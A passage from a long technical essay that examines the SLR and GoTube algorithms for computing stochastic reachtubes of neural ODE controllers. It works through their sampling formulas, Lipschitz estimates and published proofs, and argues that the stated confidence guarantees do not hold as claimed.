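|d(y) − d(x)| ≤ ‖χ(tj, y) − χ(tj, x)‖ ≤ λ‖y − x‖.

Since y is at most r(x) away from x,

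d(y) ≤ d(x) + λ · r(x) = d(x) + (μm̄ − d(x)) = μm̄.

This argument is deterministic. If λ is a true bound, the cap is certain to be safe, so the algorithm doesn't need to search it for a larger maximum.

The published theorem has a small gap. The mean value inequality requires λ to bound the stretching along the straight line from x to y, which runs through the inside of the ball. The theorem requires this bound only on a region containing the cap, which is part of the ball's surface, so the region may not contain the line. Interval arithmetic closes the gap because it works with boxes, and a box that contains the cap also contains the straight line between any two points of the cap.

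The cap and λ also depend on each other, because the cap's size depends on λ, and λ only has to hold around the cap. SLR first computes λ for the whole initial ball, which gives a small but valid cap. It then recomputes λ for a smaller region that still contains this cap. The new λ is usually smaller, so the cap grows, and SLR repeats this until the region and the cap nearly match. Each repetition requires another interval integration of the variational equation. Gruenbacher and colleagues note that using the bound for the whole ball may be faster, and Neubauer's listing does this, with one bound per time step.

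### How many samples are enough

Let x* be the starting point with the farthest trajectory. If x* lies in any cap, then m* = d(x*) ≤ μm̄, and the region contains the whole reachable set. A cap of radius r around a sample contains x* exactly when the sample is within r of x*. For a fixed r, a uniformly drawn sample satisfies this with probability

p(r) = area of a cap of radius r / area of the ball's surface.

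With samples x1, …, xN, SLR computes the probability that at least one cap contains x* as

1 − (1 − p(r1)) · (1 − p(r2)) · … · (1 − p(rN)).

The product includes only the randomly drawn points. The local maxima that the climbs find are not uniformly distributed, so they contribute only by raising m̄. The formula also treats the radii as fixed in advance, but the algorithm computes them from the samples, so it is doubtful whether the stopping rule gives the stated confidence.

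The convergence theorem avoids this difficulty by replacing all the radii with one lower bound. Every visited point has d(x) ≤ m̄, and m̄ is at least the distance d(x1) of the first sample. Every cap therefore has a radius of at least

r_bound = (μ − 1) · d(x1)/λ,

where λ now applies to the whole ball. Each further sample lands within r_bound of x* with probability p = p(r_bound), so the chance that N samples all miss is (1 − p)^N. This tends to zero as N grows. For any μ > 1 and any error probability γ, some finite number of samples is therefore enough to make Pr(μm̄ ≥ m*) at least 1 − γ. The 2021 theorem also allows μ = 1, but r_bound is then zero and the argument fails.

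As the number of samples grows, m̄ approaches m*, so the radius approaches μm*, which is 10% too large when μ = 1.1. For a fixed μ, the region therefore does not converge to the smallest ellipsoid enclosing the reachable set, although the paper concludes that it does. Even as μ approaches 1, the result is the smallest ellipsoid only among those with the chosen centre and metric.

Setting (1 − p)^N equal to γ gives the maximum number of samples:

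N_max = ln γ / ln(1 − p).

To obtain a formula for p, Gruenbacher and colleagues replace the curved cap with a flat disc that has a slightly smaller area:

p = (1 / (2√π)) · (Γ(n/2) / Γ((n + 1)/2)) · (ρ/δ0)^(n − 1), with ρ = r · √(1 − r²/(4δ0²)).

Here n is the dimension, r is r_bound, and Γ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial to fractions. The table evaluates this formula for one time step, so its entries are calculated rather than measured.

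| Dimension n | γ = 0.01, r = 0.1 δ0 | γ = 0.0001, r = 0.1 δ0 | γ = 0.01, r = 0.05 δ0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 143 | 286 | 288 |
| 3 | 1,845 | 3,689 | 7,371 |
| 4 | 21,800 | 43,600 | 174,000 |
| 12 | 4.0 × 10¹² | 7.9 × 10¹² | 8.0 × 10¹⁵ |

The flat disc makes little difference to these numbers. In three dimensions, using the exact area of the cap reduces 1,845 to 1,840.

N_max depends on the logarithm of γ, so making the error probability a hundred times smaller, from 0.01 to 0.0001, only doubles the number of samples. Raising the dimension increases the number far more, because the dimension appears in the exponent. A cap of radius 0.1 δ0 covers about 3% of a circle, but only about one part in 10¹² of the surface of a twelve-dimensional ball. A computer that simulated a million cart-pole trajectories per second would need 46 days for 4.0 × 10¹² of them, and the cart-pole tube has 100,000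 regions. The paper also gives an asymptotic bound, in which the number of samples grows like (δ0/r)^(2n). The exact formula grows much more slowly, with an exponent of n − 1, but it is still exponential in the dimension.

A radius of 0.1 δ0 is also the largest possible r_bound for μ = 1.1, because the mean value inequality gives d(x1) ≤ λδ0 and therefore r_bound ≤ (μ − 1)δ0. Many caps can be larger than r_bound, as in the stretched disc example, but the optimal metric tends to remove this advantage. For a small initial ball, the flow is nearly linear, so the metric makes the distances almost equal over the whole surface and most caps are close to the minimum size.

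The user can reduce the number of samples by accepting a wider tube. With μ = 1.5, the best-case cap radius is 0.5 δ0, and the formula gives about 114,000 samples in twelve dimensions, instead of four trillion with μ = 1.1. But the region's volume may be up to 130 times as large as necessary, rather than 3.1 times. Gruenbacher and colleagues suggest starting with a large μ and checking whether the region touches the unsafe states. If it doesn't, the algorithm can move to the next time step. Otherwise it lowers μ and continues sampling until the computed probability reaches 1 − γ again.

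### Why SLR ran out of time

The 2021 paper claimed that SLR scales to large, real-life neural ODEs, but it contained no experiments, and its analysis gave a running time exponential in the dimension. The claim did not hold when Gruenbacher and colleagues implemented the algorithm for the GoTube paper. The blow-up on the Dubins car, which has only three dimensions, occurred even after they had dealt with inefficient sampling and vanishing gradients. They could not use SLR to build tubes for their high-dimensional benchmarks.

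The polar coordinates may have caused some of the vanishing gradients. In twelve dimensions, the last angle's effect on the starting point is proportional to the product of the sines of the other ten angles. If the angles are drawn uniformly between 0 and 180 degrees, this product is typically about 1/1000, so the climb barely changes the last angle.

The GoTube paper gives three reasons for the excessive running time:

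- Interval arithmetic is a poor way to bound the Lipschitz constant of a large system.
- Gradient descent costs more in practice than a simple local search.
- Simulating many starting points is expensive.

The formula for N_max suggests that the Lipschitz bound λ is the biggest problem for SLR. SLR's regions don't depend on one another, but λ still comes from an interval version of the variational equation, where enclosure errors accumulate over time. A bound that is too large makes the tube too wide in LRT-NG, while in SLR it makes the caps too small and the search longer, which Neubauer describes as an explosion in time instead of space.

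Even in three dimensions, the number of samples grows with the square of the overestimate. In the toy example with dx/dt = x − x³, the radius from the mean value inequality was more than 600 times too large. If λδ0 were 600 times the distance d(x1) in a three-dimensional system, the caps would be 600 times smaller than in the best case. The maximum number of samples for a single time step would then rise from 1,845 to about 660 million. The Dubins car benchmark used for LRT-NG has 12,000 steps.

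## Replacing the proved Lipschitz bound with an estimate

GoTube keeps SLR's basic plan. It samples starting points on the surface of the initial ball, draws a cap around each one, and stops once the caps are likely enough to include the start of the farthest trajectory. To set the size of the caps, SLR uses interval arithmetic to prove an upper limit on the stretching factor. GoTube instead computes the stretching factor at each sampled point and estimates from the samples how much larger it could be nearby.

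### The procedure

Gruenbacher and colleagues present GoTube as two nested loops. The outer loop runs through the times t1, …, tk, and the inner loop adds samples until the confidence is high enough. At each time tj, the algorithm repeats these operations:

1. Draw a batch of starting points uniformly at random from the surface of the initial ball and add it to the samples already in use.
2. Integrate the centre and all the samples to tj in parallel, each sample together with its deformation gradient F. Older samples continue from their states at the previous time, while new ones start from time zero.
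3. Compute the distance d(x) between each sample and the propagated centre. The largest is the sample maximum m̄.
4. Compute each sample's stretching factor λx, the norm of its F.
5. Compare the stretching factors of different starting points to estimate Δλ, a limit on how fast the stretching factor changes with distance.
6. Compute the radius of every cap from λx, Δλ and the gap μm̄ − d(x).
7. Compute the probability that μm̄ is at least the true maximum. If it is below 1 − γ, return to operation 1. Otherwise output the radius μm̄ and go on to the next time.

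GoTube never discards a sample, so the number of samples never decreases along the tube. Because it carries old samples forward, it integrates each trajectory over the horizon only once, which removes SLR's most wasteful repetition.

The published listing draws the first batch of samples from the surface of the ball but later batches from the whole ball. The probability calculation assumes that every sample lies on the surface, so an implementation should draw all batches from there.

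### What GoTube leaves out

Dropping interval arithmetic removes the loose bounds that made SLR's caps so small. GoTube needs F only along trajectories it already integrates, so computing each λx takes one extra matrix norm. But GoTube's caps are safe only with a certain probability.

GoTube also drops the gradient climb from each sample to a local maximum. The integrations in a climb must run one after another, whereas a graphics processor can integrate thousands of random samples at once. Gruenbacher and colleagues compensate for the missing climb by using more samples.

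In two dimensions this is a good trade. For example, suppose a linear flow doubles horizontal distances and halves vertical ones, and the initial radius is 1. If we sample 100 random points on the circle, the probability that at least one lies within 5 degrees of the horizontal axis is 99.7%. The flow moves any such point to a distance of at least 1.99 from the center, and the true maximum is 2.

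The trade is worse in twelve dimensions. If the flow doubles one direction and halves the other eleven, the best of 20,000 random points typically reaches a distance of only about 1.8. Multiplying by μ = 1.1 gives 1.98, still slightly below the true maximum of 2, which a climb would reach. In this example, the volume-minimising metric can compensate by turning the stretched ellipsoid back into a ball, so that all surface points have the same distance and any sampled point attains the maximum.

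### The radius of a cap

Let x be a sample and y another surface point at most r away from it. By the mean value inequality, the distances d(x) and d(y) differ by at most ‖y − x‖ times the largest stretching factor on the line between the two points. GoTube has not computed that factor, but if the stretching factor changes by at most Δλ per unit of distance, it is at most λx + Δλ · r. Therefore

d(y) ≤ d(x) + (λx + Δλ · r) · r.

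The cap is safe as long as the right-hand side does not exceed μm̄. The largest such r satisfies

λx · r + Δλ · r² = μm̄ − d(x).

Writing g for the gap μm̄ − d(x), the positive solution of this quadratic equation is

r = (−λx + √(λx² + 4 · Δλ · g)) / (2 · Δλ).

For λx = 1.5, Δλ = 10 and g = 0.05, the square root is √4.25 ≈ 2.062, so r ≈ 0.562/20 ≈ 0.028. If the stretching factor were the same everywhere, the radius would be 0.05/1.5 ≈ 0.033. Allowing for variation in the factor reduces the cap's radius by about 16%.

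The formula fails when Δλ = 0, as in a linear system, and loses digits when Δλ · g is very small. The equivalent form r = 2g / (λx + √(λx² + 4 · Δλ · g)) avoids both problems.

An overestimate of Δλ only slows the computation, because it makes the caps smaller. With Δλ = 100 instead of 10, the radius falls from 0.028 to 0.016, and the cap covers about a third of its former area in three dimensions and about 1/460 in twelve. An underestimate is dangerous because if the program uses 10 when the true value is 100, the distance within the cap could exceed μm̄ by about 0.07, which is more than the whole gap.

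The derivation is slightly more cautious than necessary. It applies the largest possible stretching factor along the entire line, although the factor can only grow gradually from λx. Integrating along the line halves the Δλ · r² term, which gives r ≈ 0.030 in the example. This radius is only 8% larger, but in twelve dimensions it more than doubles the area of the cap.

### Estimating how fast the stretching factor varies

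Δλ should be a Lipschitz constant of the stretching factor, meaning that it is at least as large as the difference quotient |λa − λb| / ‖a − b‖ for every pair of starting points a and b. A finite sample cannot establish this for every pair, so the appendix to the GoTube paper uses four statistical tools to derive a value that the quotients from a random set of pairs are unlikely to exceed.

**Block maxima.** The procedure draws m random pairs of points from the initial ball, computes the difference quotient of each pair and keeps the largest quotient, X. It repeats this n times with fresh pairs, giving n independent values of X. Let F(x) be the unknown probability that X is at most x. For the rest of the derivation, F denotes this function, not the deformation gradient. Let F̂(x) be the share of the n observed values that are at most x.

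**The generalised extreme value distribution.** The central limit theorem explains why averages of many random numbers tend to follow a bell curve. The Fisher–Tippett–Gnedenko theorem is its counterpart for maxima. If suitably rescaled maxima settle into any stable distribution at all, it has the form

G(x) = exp(−(1 + ξ(x − a)/b)^(−1/ξ)).

Here a sets the location, b the width and ξ the shape of the upper tail. The distribution has a finite upper limit if ξ is negative and an unbounded, heavy upper tail if ξ is positive. If ξ = 0, it is the Gumbel distribution, exp(−e^(−(x − a)/b)). MathWorks' *Model data with the generalized extreme value distribution* demonstrates the usual procedure, which fits the curve to block maxima, compares it with the data and reads off a quantile. In GoTube, if the stretching factor has a finite Lipschitz constant on the ball, X cannot exceed it, so a positive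 ξ suggests that m is too small for the theorem to apply.

**The Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality.** A finite sample can make F̂ larger than the true F, which would make large difference quotients look rarer than they are. The inequality limits this error for all x at once. The probability that F̂ exceeds F anywhere by more than ε is at most e^(−2nε²). Allowing an error probability α, which may be at most 0.5, gives the margin

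ε = √(ln(1/α) / (2n)).

The misfit term accounts for the fitted curve G, which may also differ from the data. The usual measure is the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, which TU Delft's course material for 2022–23 defines as the maximum distance between the empirical and the fitted distribution function. GoTube needs only a one-sided version, D, the largest amount by which G lies above the empirical function F̂.

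Subtracting both corrections from the fitted curve gives

F_L(x) = G(x) − ε − D.

G − D never exceeds F̂, by the definition of D. The inequality implies that, with probability at least 1 − α, F̂ − ε never exceeds F. F_L is therefore a lower bound on F with the same probability, and Δλ is the point where F_L reaches a chosen level.

The level depends on how the proof divides the error probability. The final guarantee requires a cap to contain the farthest starting point and the distance bound to hold there. The proof assigns each of these events probability √(1 − γ), so that the two probabilities multiply to 1 − γ. The distance bound in turn requires F_L to lie below F and X to lie below Δλ, and the proof assigns each of these events probability (1 − γ)^(1/4). For γ = 0.1, the two levels are 0.949 and 0.974.

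Suppose γ = 0.1, n = 5,000 and D = 0.004, and the fit is a Gumbel distribution with a = 8 and b = 1. The allowed error α is 1 − 0.974 = 0.026, so ε ≈ 0.019. For F_L to equal 0.974, G has to reach 0.974 + 0.019 + 0.004 ≈ 0.997, which happens at Δλ ≈ 13.8. Without the corrections ε and D, Δλ would be 11.6. In the earlier cap example, this increase would shrink the radius by less than 3%, because the λx · r term dominates when caps are small.

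### How many maxima the lemma needs

The corrections have a consequence that the GoTube paper does not discuss. G never exceeds 1, so F_L never exceeds 1 − ε − D. If ε is too large, F_L doesn't reach the required level anywhere and there is no Δλ to read off. Even with a perfect fit, ε must not exceed 1 − (1 − γ)^(1/4), which sets a minimum for n:

| Confidence 1 − γ | Level that F_L must reach | Minimum number of maxima n |
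|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.974 | 2,700 |
| 95% | 0.987 | 13,400 |
| 99% | 0.9975 | 475,000 |

Each maximum needs m pairs of points, and each point needs its own integration of the deformation gradient. The paper doesn't state which n and m its experiments used. Its plotted Dubins-car tube has 99% confidence and used 20,000 samples. These form at most 10,000 separate pairs, too few for 475,000 independent maxima. The program must have drawn more points, reused points across pairs (which breaks the independence that the lemma assumes) or estimated Δλ in some other way.

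The paper defines Δλ as a quantile in the theorem, but calls it an "expected" difference quotient in the listing and mentions "mean Lipschitz statistics" in the accompanying text. A mean can be far smaller than a high quantile, so a program that used the mean would draw larger caps than the theorem permits. A new implementation should use the quantile.

It could also leave out the extreme value distribution. Because G − D never rises above F̂, the fitted curve never gives a smaller Δλ than the raw data would with the same margin ε. The lemma holds for any curve G, however badly it fits, so its statistical guarantee comes entirely from the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality.

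It is even simpler to use the largest of the n observed maxima as Δλ. The probability that n independent draws all fall below the 0.9975 quantile is at most 0.9975^n, which is below 0.0025 once n reaches about 2,400. This gives the lemma's statement about X at 99% confidence with about 1/200 as many maxima.

Neither rule prevents the paired points from being too far apart. Two random points in a twelve-dimensional ball are usually more than δ0 apart, while a cap may have a radius of only 0.1 δ0. The difference quotients therefore measure how much the stretching factor changes over long distances, but GoTube applies the result to short ones. A sharp local change can largely average out over a long distance.

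### Earlier estimates of Lipschitz constants

Statisticians had used extreme values to estimate Lipschitz constants before GoTube. In *Estimation of the Lipschitz Constant of a Function*, Wood and Zhang (1996) repeatedly sampled pairs of nearby points, recorded the steepest slope in each group and fitted a reverse Weibull distribution, the extreme value distribution with a finite upper limit. They used the fitted upper limit as their estimate of the Lipschitz constant. GoTube's quantile is a weaker target, because a small share of random draws can exceed it.

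Weng, Zhang and colleagues brought the idea to neural networks in *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2018). Their CLEVER score estimates how much an input, such as an image, has to change before a classifier changes its answer. To compute it, they sample gradients around the input, fit a reverse Weibull distribution to the largest in each batch, and use the distribution's upper limit as a local Lipschitz constant. They then divide the classifier's margin, the lead of its chosen answer over a rival, by this constant. An underestimated constant therefore makes the classifier look more robust than it is.

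Ian Goodfellow objected in the same year, in *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size*. A network can be nearly flat almost everywhere, like a staircase, and still change its output steeply in a few narrow places. Random samples nearly always land on the flat parts, so CLEVER can give a large safe distance even when a small perturbation would change the output. He also argued more generally that users need a lower bound on the safe distance, which an estimate of that bound does not provide.

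Weng and colleagues responded with *On Extensions of CLEVER* (2018). For networks whose gradients are hidden by a non-differentiable processing step, they compute gradients through a smooth approximation of that step. They also introduce a second-order score for twice-differentiable classifiers, which combines the gradient at the input with an estimate of how fast the gradient varies. This resembles GoTube's combination of λx and Δλ. These changes handle some forms of gradient masking, but Goodfellow's general point still applies because the result is still an estimate.

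His objection applies to GoTube as well, even though the flow of a smooth differential equation has no literal steps. In the toy system dx/dt = x − x³ with starting points from −0.01 to 0.11, the stretching factor at time 10 is about 22,000 at zero. But it exceeds 1 only within about 0.0013 of zero, a region that makes up 2% of the interval. With 100 random starting points, there is a 12% chance that none falls in this region. If none does, every computed stretching factor is below 1, and nothing in the sample indicates that neighbouring trajectories can separate.

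Gruenbacher and colleagues cite neither Wood and Zhang nor CLEVER, so their paper does not address the objection. Robotics researchers use similar estimates when a robot plans its movements with a learned model. In *Model Error Propagation via Learned Contraction Metrics for Safe Feedback Motion Planning*, Chou, Ozay and Berenson estimate a Lipschitz constant of the model's error that is valid with a given probability, and state that their safety guarantee depends on the estimate being valid.

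### Settings and their costs

Neubauer has made GoTube freely available on GitHub. It is written with JAX, a Python library that computes derivatives automatically and runs calculations in parallel. The file *stochastic_reachtube.py*, which integrates the trajectories and measures their distances, sets these defaults:

| Setting | Default | Cost of a stricter or larger value |
|---|---|---|
| Error probability γ | 0.01 | A smaller γ needs more samples and more maxima for Δλ |
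| Tightness factor μ | 1.5 | A smaller μ shrinks the caps, so covering the surface takes more samples |
| Batch size | 1 | A larger batch needs more memory but makes better use of the hardware |
| Time step between regions | 0.1 s | A smaller step means more regions, each with its own caps and probability |
| Solver tolerances | 10⁻¹⁰ | A smaller tolerance makes each integration slower |

For caps of a fixed size, lowering the error probability γ from 0.1 to 0.01 multiplies the number of samples needed to cover the farthest starting point by only 1.8. But the minimum number of maxima in the lemma grows from 2,700 to 475,000. A program that follows the lemma literally therefore needs much more computation to increase confidence than the coverage formula suggests.

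GoTube uses SLR's coverage formula, so the number of samples still rises steeply with the dimension when the tightness factor μ is small. A usage example in the code builds a one-second tube for the neural cart-pole with μ = 1.5, γ = 0.05 and batches of 10,000. If the stretching factor barely varies and the metric makes all distances nearly equal, the caps have a radius of about 0.5 δ0, and the formula requires about 91,000 samples, or ten batches.

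With μ = 1.1, the same calculation gives more than three trillion. But Gruenbacher and colleagues report cart-pole tubes with μ = 1.1 from runs limited to one hour. If their program applied the formula, most of its caps must have been much larger than 0.1 δ0. This can happen when the metric leaves the reachable set elongated, because most samples then have distances far below m̄ and large gaps.

**Batch size.** The program checks the probability only after each complete batch, so a very large batch can generate more samples than needed. Memory per sample grows with the square of the dimension because each sample carries its deformation gradient. A cart-pole sample has 156 numbers, or about 1.2 kilobytes in double precision. In a 100-dimensional system, a sample takes 81 kilobytes and a batch of 10,000 takes 0.8 gigabytes, not counting the solver's working copies.

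LRT-NG needed tiny time steps to keep its enclosures from growing too large. GoTube's solver chooses its internal steps separately, so the user's time step only determines how often the tube has a region. The cart-pole example uses a step of 0.02 seconds, which gives 50 regions for one second, compared with 100,000 in LRT-NG's test. This saves a great deal of computation but leaves longer intervals between regions, during which the tube gives no bound on the states.

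The program integrates the centre and its deformation gradient over the whole horizon before it processes the samples. A separate routine converts the gradient at each time into a matrix A, which defines the metric: the distance of a sample from the centre is ‖A(χ(t, x) − χ(t, x0))‖. At time zero, A is the identity. Computing the metric takes only one additional trajectory, which is little computation compared with the sampling. The choice of A that minimises volume is the inverse of the centre's gradient. This inverse becomes unreliable when the flow contracts strongly in some direction, because once the gradient in that direction falls below the solver's tolerance, the inverse consists mostly of numerical error.

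Unlike LRT-NG's solver, JAX's adaptive solver controls its error only approximately and does not return a proved enclosure. The confidence level therefore does not account for integration error. The program passes a whole batch to the solver in one call, so all trajectories share the same internal steps and the hardest one slows down the rest. The solver calls in this file don't use the two available settings for the maximum step size.

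The tolerance of 10⁻¹⁰ makes sense only in double precision, which JAX does not use unless the program enables it. The file does not enable it, so the calling code must do so. In single precision, rounding a state near 1 introduces an error of up to about 6 × 10⁻⁸. For the cart-pole, whose initial radius is 0.0001, that is 0.06% of the distances the program measures.

When the program carries old samples forward, each solver call restarts time at zero. An equation that depends explicitly on time, such as one with a sin t term, therefore receives the wrong time in every step after the first. The GoTube paper's remedy is to add time to the state as an extra variable whose derivative is 1. This raises the dimension by one, and because the initial ball spans every dimension, the tube also covers small variations in the starting time.

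The model must also be differentiable, since the program needs ∂f/∂x at every point along each trajectory. *TubeDAgger* (2025), a method for training a controller with fewer expert interventions, uses GoTube to bound the states that a learned expert policy visits. The paper describes GoTube as suitable for black-box models, but a simulator that returns only trajectories would not supply the derivatives that the caps require.

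## What the stated confidence covers

If the proof behind GoTube held, a stated confidence of 99% would mean that, over repeated runs with fresh samples, at most 1% of tubes miss a reachable state. It would not mean that at most 1% of trajectories escape, and users can't tell from it whether their own tube is one of the faulty ones.

### Choosing among tubes

The confidence applies to the procedure, so it no longer holds for a result that a user picks from repeated runs. Suppose a controller can reach an unsafe state at one of the listed times. Every correct tube then touches the unsafe set, so any tube that stays clear of it must be wrong. If 1% of runs produce such a tube, a user who keeps changing the random seed until one appears will need about 100 runs on average.

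In the SLR paper, Gruenbacher and colleagues suggest lowering the tightness factor μ whenever the region touches the unsafe set. This carries a milder version of the same risk, because each attempt with a lower μ is another chance to produce a region that is too small, and the error probabilities can add up across attempts.

The probability that a controller is safe once its tube has stayed clear depends not only on the confidence but also on how many of the controllers checked are unsafe. Suppose a team checks 1,000 controllers, of which 100 are unsafe. With 99% confidence, on average at most one unsafe controller passes, along with up to 900 safe ones, so nearly every pass may be correct. If 990 of the 1,000 are unsafe and γ is unchanged, about ten unsafe controllers may pass along with at most ten safe ones, so half of the passes may be wrong.

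All of this assumes the procedure really succeeds 99% of the time. The objections below come from working through the published proofs and recalculating their numbers, so a reader with the papers can check them.

### The stopping formula ignores where the caps are

SLR and GoTube both stop sampling once the coverage formula

1 − (1 − p(r1)) · (1 − p(r2)) · … · (1 − p(rN))

is large enough. Here p(r), the chance that a random surface point lands within r of the farthest trajectory's starting point x*, is correct if we choose r before drawing the sample. But the algorithm chooses r afterwards, from the gap μm̄ − d(x) between the tube's radius and the sample's own distance.

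The radius of a cap therefore depends on where its sample landed. Samples near x* have distances close to the maximum, so their gaps and caps are small. Samples far from x* often have short distances and large caps. The largest caps thus tend to be too far from x* to reach it, but the formula counts them as if they could be anywhere.

The program cannot correct for this because the function that computes the probability does not take the positions of the samples as input. In the published conference version, Gruenbacher and colleagues list its inputs as γ, the cap radii, the dimension and the initial radius. Mathematicians have studied random caps and arcs for decades, but under different assumptions. For example, *Coverage processes on spheres and condition numbers for linear programming* (2007) mentions an exact formula for the probability that arcs of different lengths cover a circle,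 which requires the lengths to be random and independent.

A linear flow in twelve dimensions shows how much this matters. Suppose the flow leaves the first coordinate unchanged and shrinks the other eleven almost to zero. The initial ball has radius 1 and is centred at the origin, and we measure distances in the ordinary Euclidean norm. Then:

- The distance of a trajectory from the propagated centre is d(x) = |x₁|.
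- The stretching factor is 1 everywhere, so Δλ = 0 and the program has nothing to estimate.
- With μ = 1.1, the cap around a sample has radius r = 1.1 m̄ − |x₁|, and every cap is certain to be safe.

Any error in the confidence must therefore come from the stopping formula. For the exact area of a cap, we can use the formula that Cook (2023), in *Area and volume of hypersphere cap*, gives for any dimension. In twelve dimensions, the share of the surface inside a cap is

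p(r) = ½ · I(sin²θ; 11/2, 1/2), with θ = 2 · arcsin(r/2),

where I is the regularised incomplete beta function, available in most numerical libraries.

The true maximum distance is 1, at the two ends of the first axis. The tube is correct exactly when 1.1 m̄ is at least 1, so at least one sample must have |x₁| ≥ 0.909. Almost all points on the surface of a twelve-dimensional ball have a much smaller |x₁|, so a random sample meets this condition with probability 1.67 × 10⁻⁵. Reaching 99% confidence therefore takes about 276,000 samples.

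The formula stops the search far too early. GoTube's proof requires a coverage probability of √0.99, or 99.5%, for an overall confidence of 99%. A typical run reaches that probability after about 1,400 samples. The sample maximum is then about 0.83, so the tube has a radius of 0.91 and misses every trajectory with |x₁| above that. Only about 2.4% of runs would produce a correct tube.

Samples with x₁ close to zero cause most of the error. They are common, and each has a cap of radius 0.91, which covers almost 2% of the surface. A few hundred are enough to bring the formula's result close to 100%. But they are about 1.4 away from both ends of the axis, so none of their caps contains a farthest starting point.

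The same calculation in other dimensions shows where the formula starts to fail:

| Dimension | Typical number of samples at which the formula stops | Samples needed for 99% confidence | Share of runs that give a correct tube |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 31 | 15 | over 99.9% |
| 4 | 65 | 140 | 94% |
| 6 | 140 | 1,010 | 54% |
| 12 | 1,400 | 276,000 | 2.4% |

In two dimensions, the formula gives a sample count twice as large as necessary. By six dimensions, nearly half of the tubes are wrong. The share of correct tubes is somewhat higher than expected from the typical number of samples, because runs that happen to find a long distance stop early while the others continue.

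### When the formula is too lenient

The volume-minimising metric would make all distances in this example equal, so the first sample would give the true maximum. The error in the formula would then be in the opposite direction, since it would require trillions of unnecessary further samples.

The formula is therefore too strict when all trajectories end about equally far from the centre, and it can be far too lenient when a few end much farther away than the rest. The metric comes from the deformation gradient at the centre, so it equalises the distances only if the flow is close to linear across the whole ball. The distances can still differ greatly if the ball is large, the horizon is long or the controller is strongly nonlinear.

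This casts doubt on the neural cart-pole results with μ = 1.1. If the program used the published formula, those runs could finish within an hour only because many caps were large, which means the distances varied a lot. The formula can be too lenient when distances vary that much. The cart-pole tubes may still be correct, but the formula doesn't establish that they are correct 99% of the time.

The convergence theorems avoid the error because they replace all the radii with a single lower bound, which the first sample determines. In the GoTube preprint of December 2021, Gruenbacher and colleagues write this bound using a sample's stretching factor λx but don't specify which sample. The argument works only with the largest stretching factor, but the bound is easy to correct.

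The theorem proves that some finite number of samples is enough, but it doesn't justify stopping when the program does. In the twelve-dimensional example, the first sample typically has a distance of about 0.2, so the lower bound on the cap radius is 0.02. With this radius, the theorem requires about 2 × 10²⁰ samples for 99% confidence. The program stops after 1,400 because it uses a different formula.

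### A bound for random pairs, applied to a point that isn't random

In the linear example, the program had the exact stretching factor. In a nonlinear system, it has to use the estimate Δλ, and the lemma behind that estimate guarantees only that a new random pair of points is unlikely to give a larger value.

To show that the cap around a sample x is safe, the preprint's proof must then bound the stretching factor along the line from x to every other point y in the cap. It applies the probability for a random pair to each such y. This step is invalid because a property that holds for 99% of random pairs can fail for every pair that includes one particular point.

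The proof needs the bound to hold at x*, the point whose trajectory ends farthest away. The flow determines x* before the program draws any samples, and x* is more likely than most points to be in a region where the flow stretches strongly. A bound that holds for most points may therefore fail at x*.

In twelve dimensions, random pairs can miss a large region. The points of the initial ball within 0.3 δ0 of x* make up less than 0.3¹², or about one part in two million, of the ball's volume. If the program uses 1,000 pairs for each maximum difference quotient, the chance that any of the 2,000 points falls in this region is at most about 0.1%. That is below the 0.25% of maxima that the lemma allows to exceed Δλ at 99% confidence, so the flow could stretch strongly throughout the region with hardly any effect on Δλ.

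This can make a cap unsafe. Suppose that δ0 = 1, μm̄ = 1.1, and the stretching factor is close to 1 outside the region but up to 3 inside it. Suppose also that a sample x lies 0.5 from x* and has d(x) = 0.5. If Δλ is close to zero, the program gives x a cap of radius 0.6, which contains x*. Along the line from x to x*, d can increase by 0.2 before the region begins and by another 0.9 inside it. The trajectory from x* can therefore end up to 1.6 from the centre, well outside the tube.

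This gap matters less when the caps are small. A cap that contains x* then belongs to a sample close to x*, where the program has computed the stretching factor exactly, so an error could only come from the factor changing over that short distance. But small caps require a huge number of samples in high dimensions, so the runs that finish quickly rely most on Δλ.

The proof also multiplies two probabilities of √(1 − γ), one for a cap containing x* and one for that cap being safe, although the two events may depend on each other. Any dependence has little effect on the stated confidence, because the probability that at least one event fails is no more than the sum of the two error probabilities. For γ = 0.01, this reduces the confidence from 99% to 98.997% at worst.

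The number of maxima also limits what a program can claim. Let α = 1 − √(1 − γ). The theorem for a single cap needs a quantile that exists only if the number of independent maxima is at least

n = ln(1/α) / (2α²).

This requires at least 564 maxima for γ = 0.1, about 2,870 for γ = 0.05 and about 105,000 for γ = 0.01. The final guarantee splits the error probability once more, which raises these minimums to the ones calculated earlier.

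### Two published versions of the guarantee

The preprint and the conference version of the GoTube paper define the true maximum differently. In the preprint, Gruenbacher and colleagues define m* as the largest distance over the whole initial ball.

In the conference version, Gruenbacher and colleagues define m* as the largest distance over a set of m points in the ball. The theorem about caps likewise now concerns the distances of m points inside a cap. This wording is closer to what the lemma could support, since the lemma considers the largest quotient among m random pairs.

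The paper adds that this should hold "for any m-dimensional set", which can be read in two ways. If it means every possible set of m points, one of those sets contains x*, so the guarantee is as strong as the preprint's and has the same gap in its proof.

If the m points are instead a fresh random sample, the guarantee is much weaker. It means only that m new random trajectories will probably all stay inside the tube, which is closer to a probability-mass guarantee than to containment. If m is 1,000 and a tube misses one in every 100,000 trajectories, the chance that all 1,000 new trajectories stay inside is still just over 99%, so the tube would meet the guarantee even though it misses some reachable states.

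Other parts of the conference paper still contain the stronger claim. Its definition of the tube's radius refers to the maximum over the whole ball, and its abstract states that the tube encloses all executions that start there. The instructions that Gruenbacher and colleagues publish with the code also describe a stochastic reachtube as the set of all reachable states. A user who cites the conference paper for a claim about every starting point therefore relies on the abstract and the definitions more than on the theorem.

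### One time step or the whole tube

Both algorithms compute their probability separately for each time step, but a user who wants to know whether a controller ever enters an unsafe state needs all the regions to be correct at once. In the SLR paper, Gruenbacher and colleagues say the confidence "holds also for the whole Reachtube", because a reachtube is a series of regions. This doesn't follow, since each additional region adds another chance of error.

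In GoTube's instructions, Gruenbacher and colleagues call their one-second cart-pole example with γ = 0.05 a 95% confidence reachtube, but the 0.05 error probability applies to each of the tube's 50 regions. The probability that at least one region is wrong is at most the sum of the individual error probabilities, which is 50 × 0.05 = 2.5. No probability exceeds 1, so this bound guarantees nothing about the whole tube.

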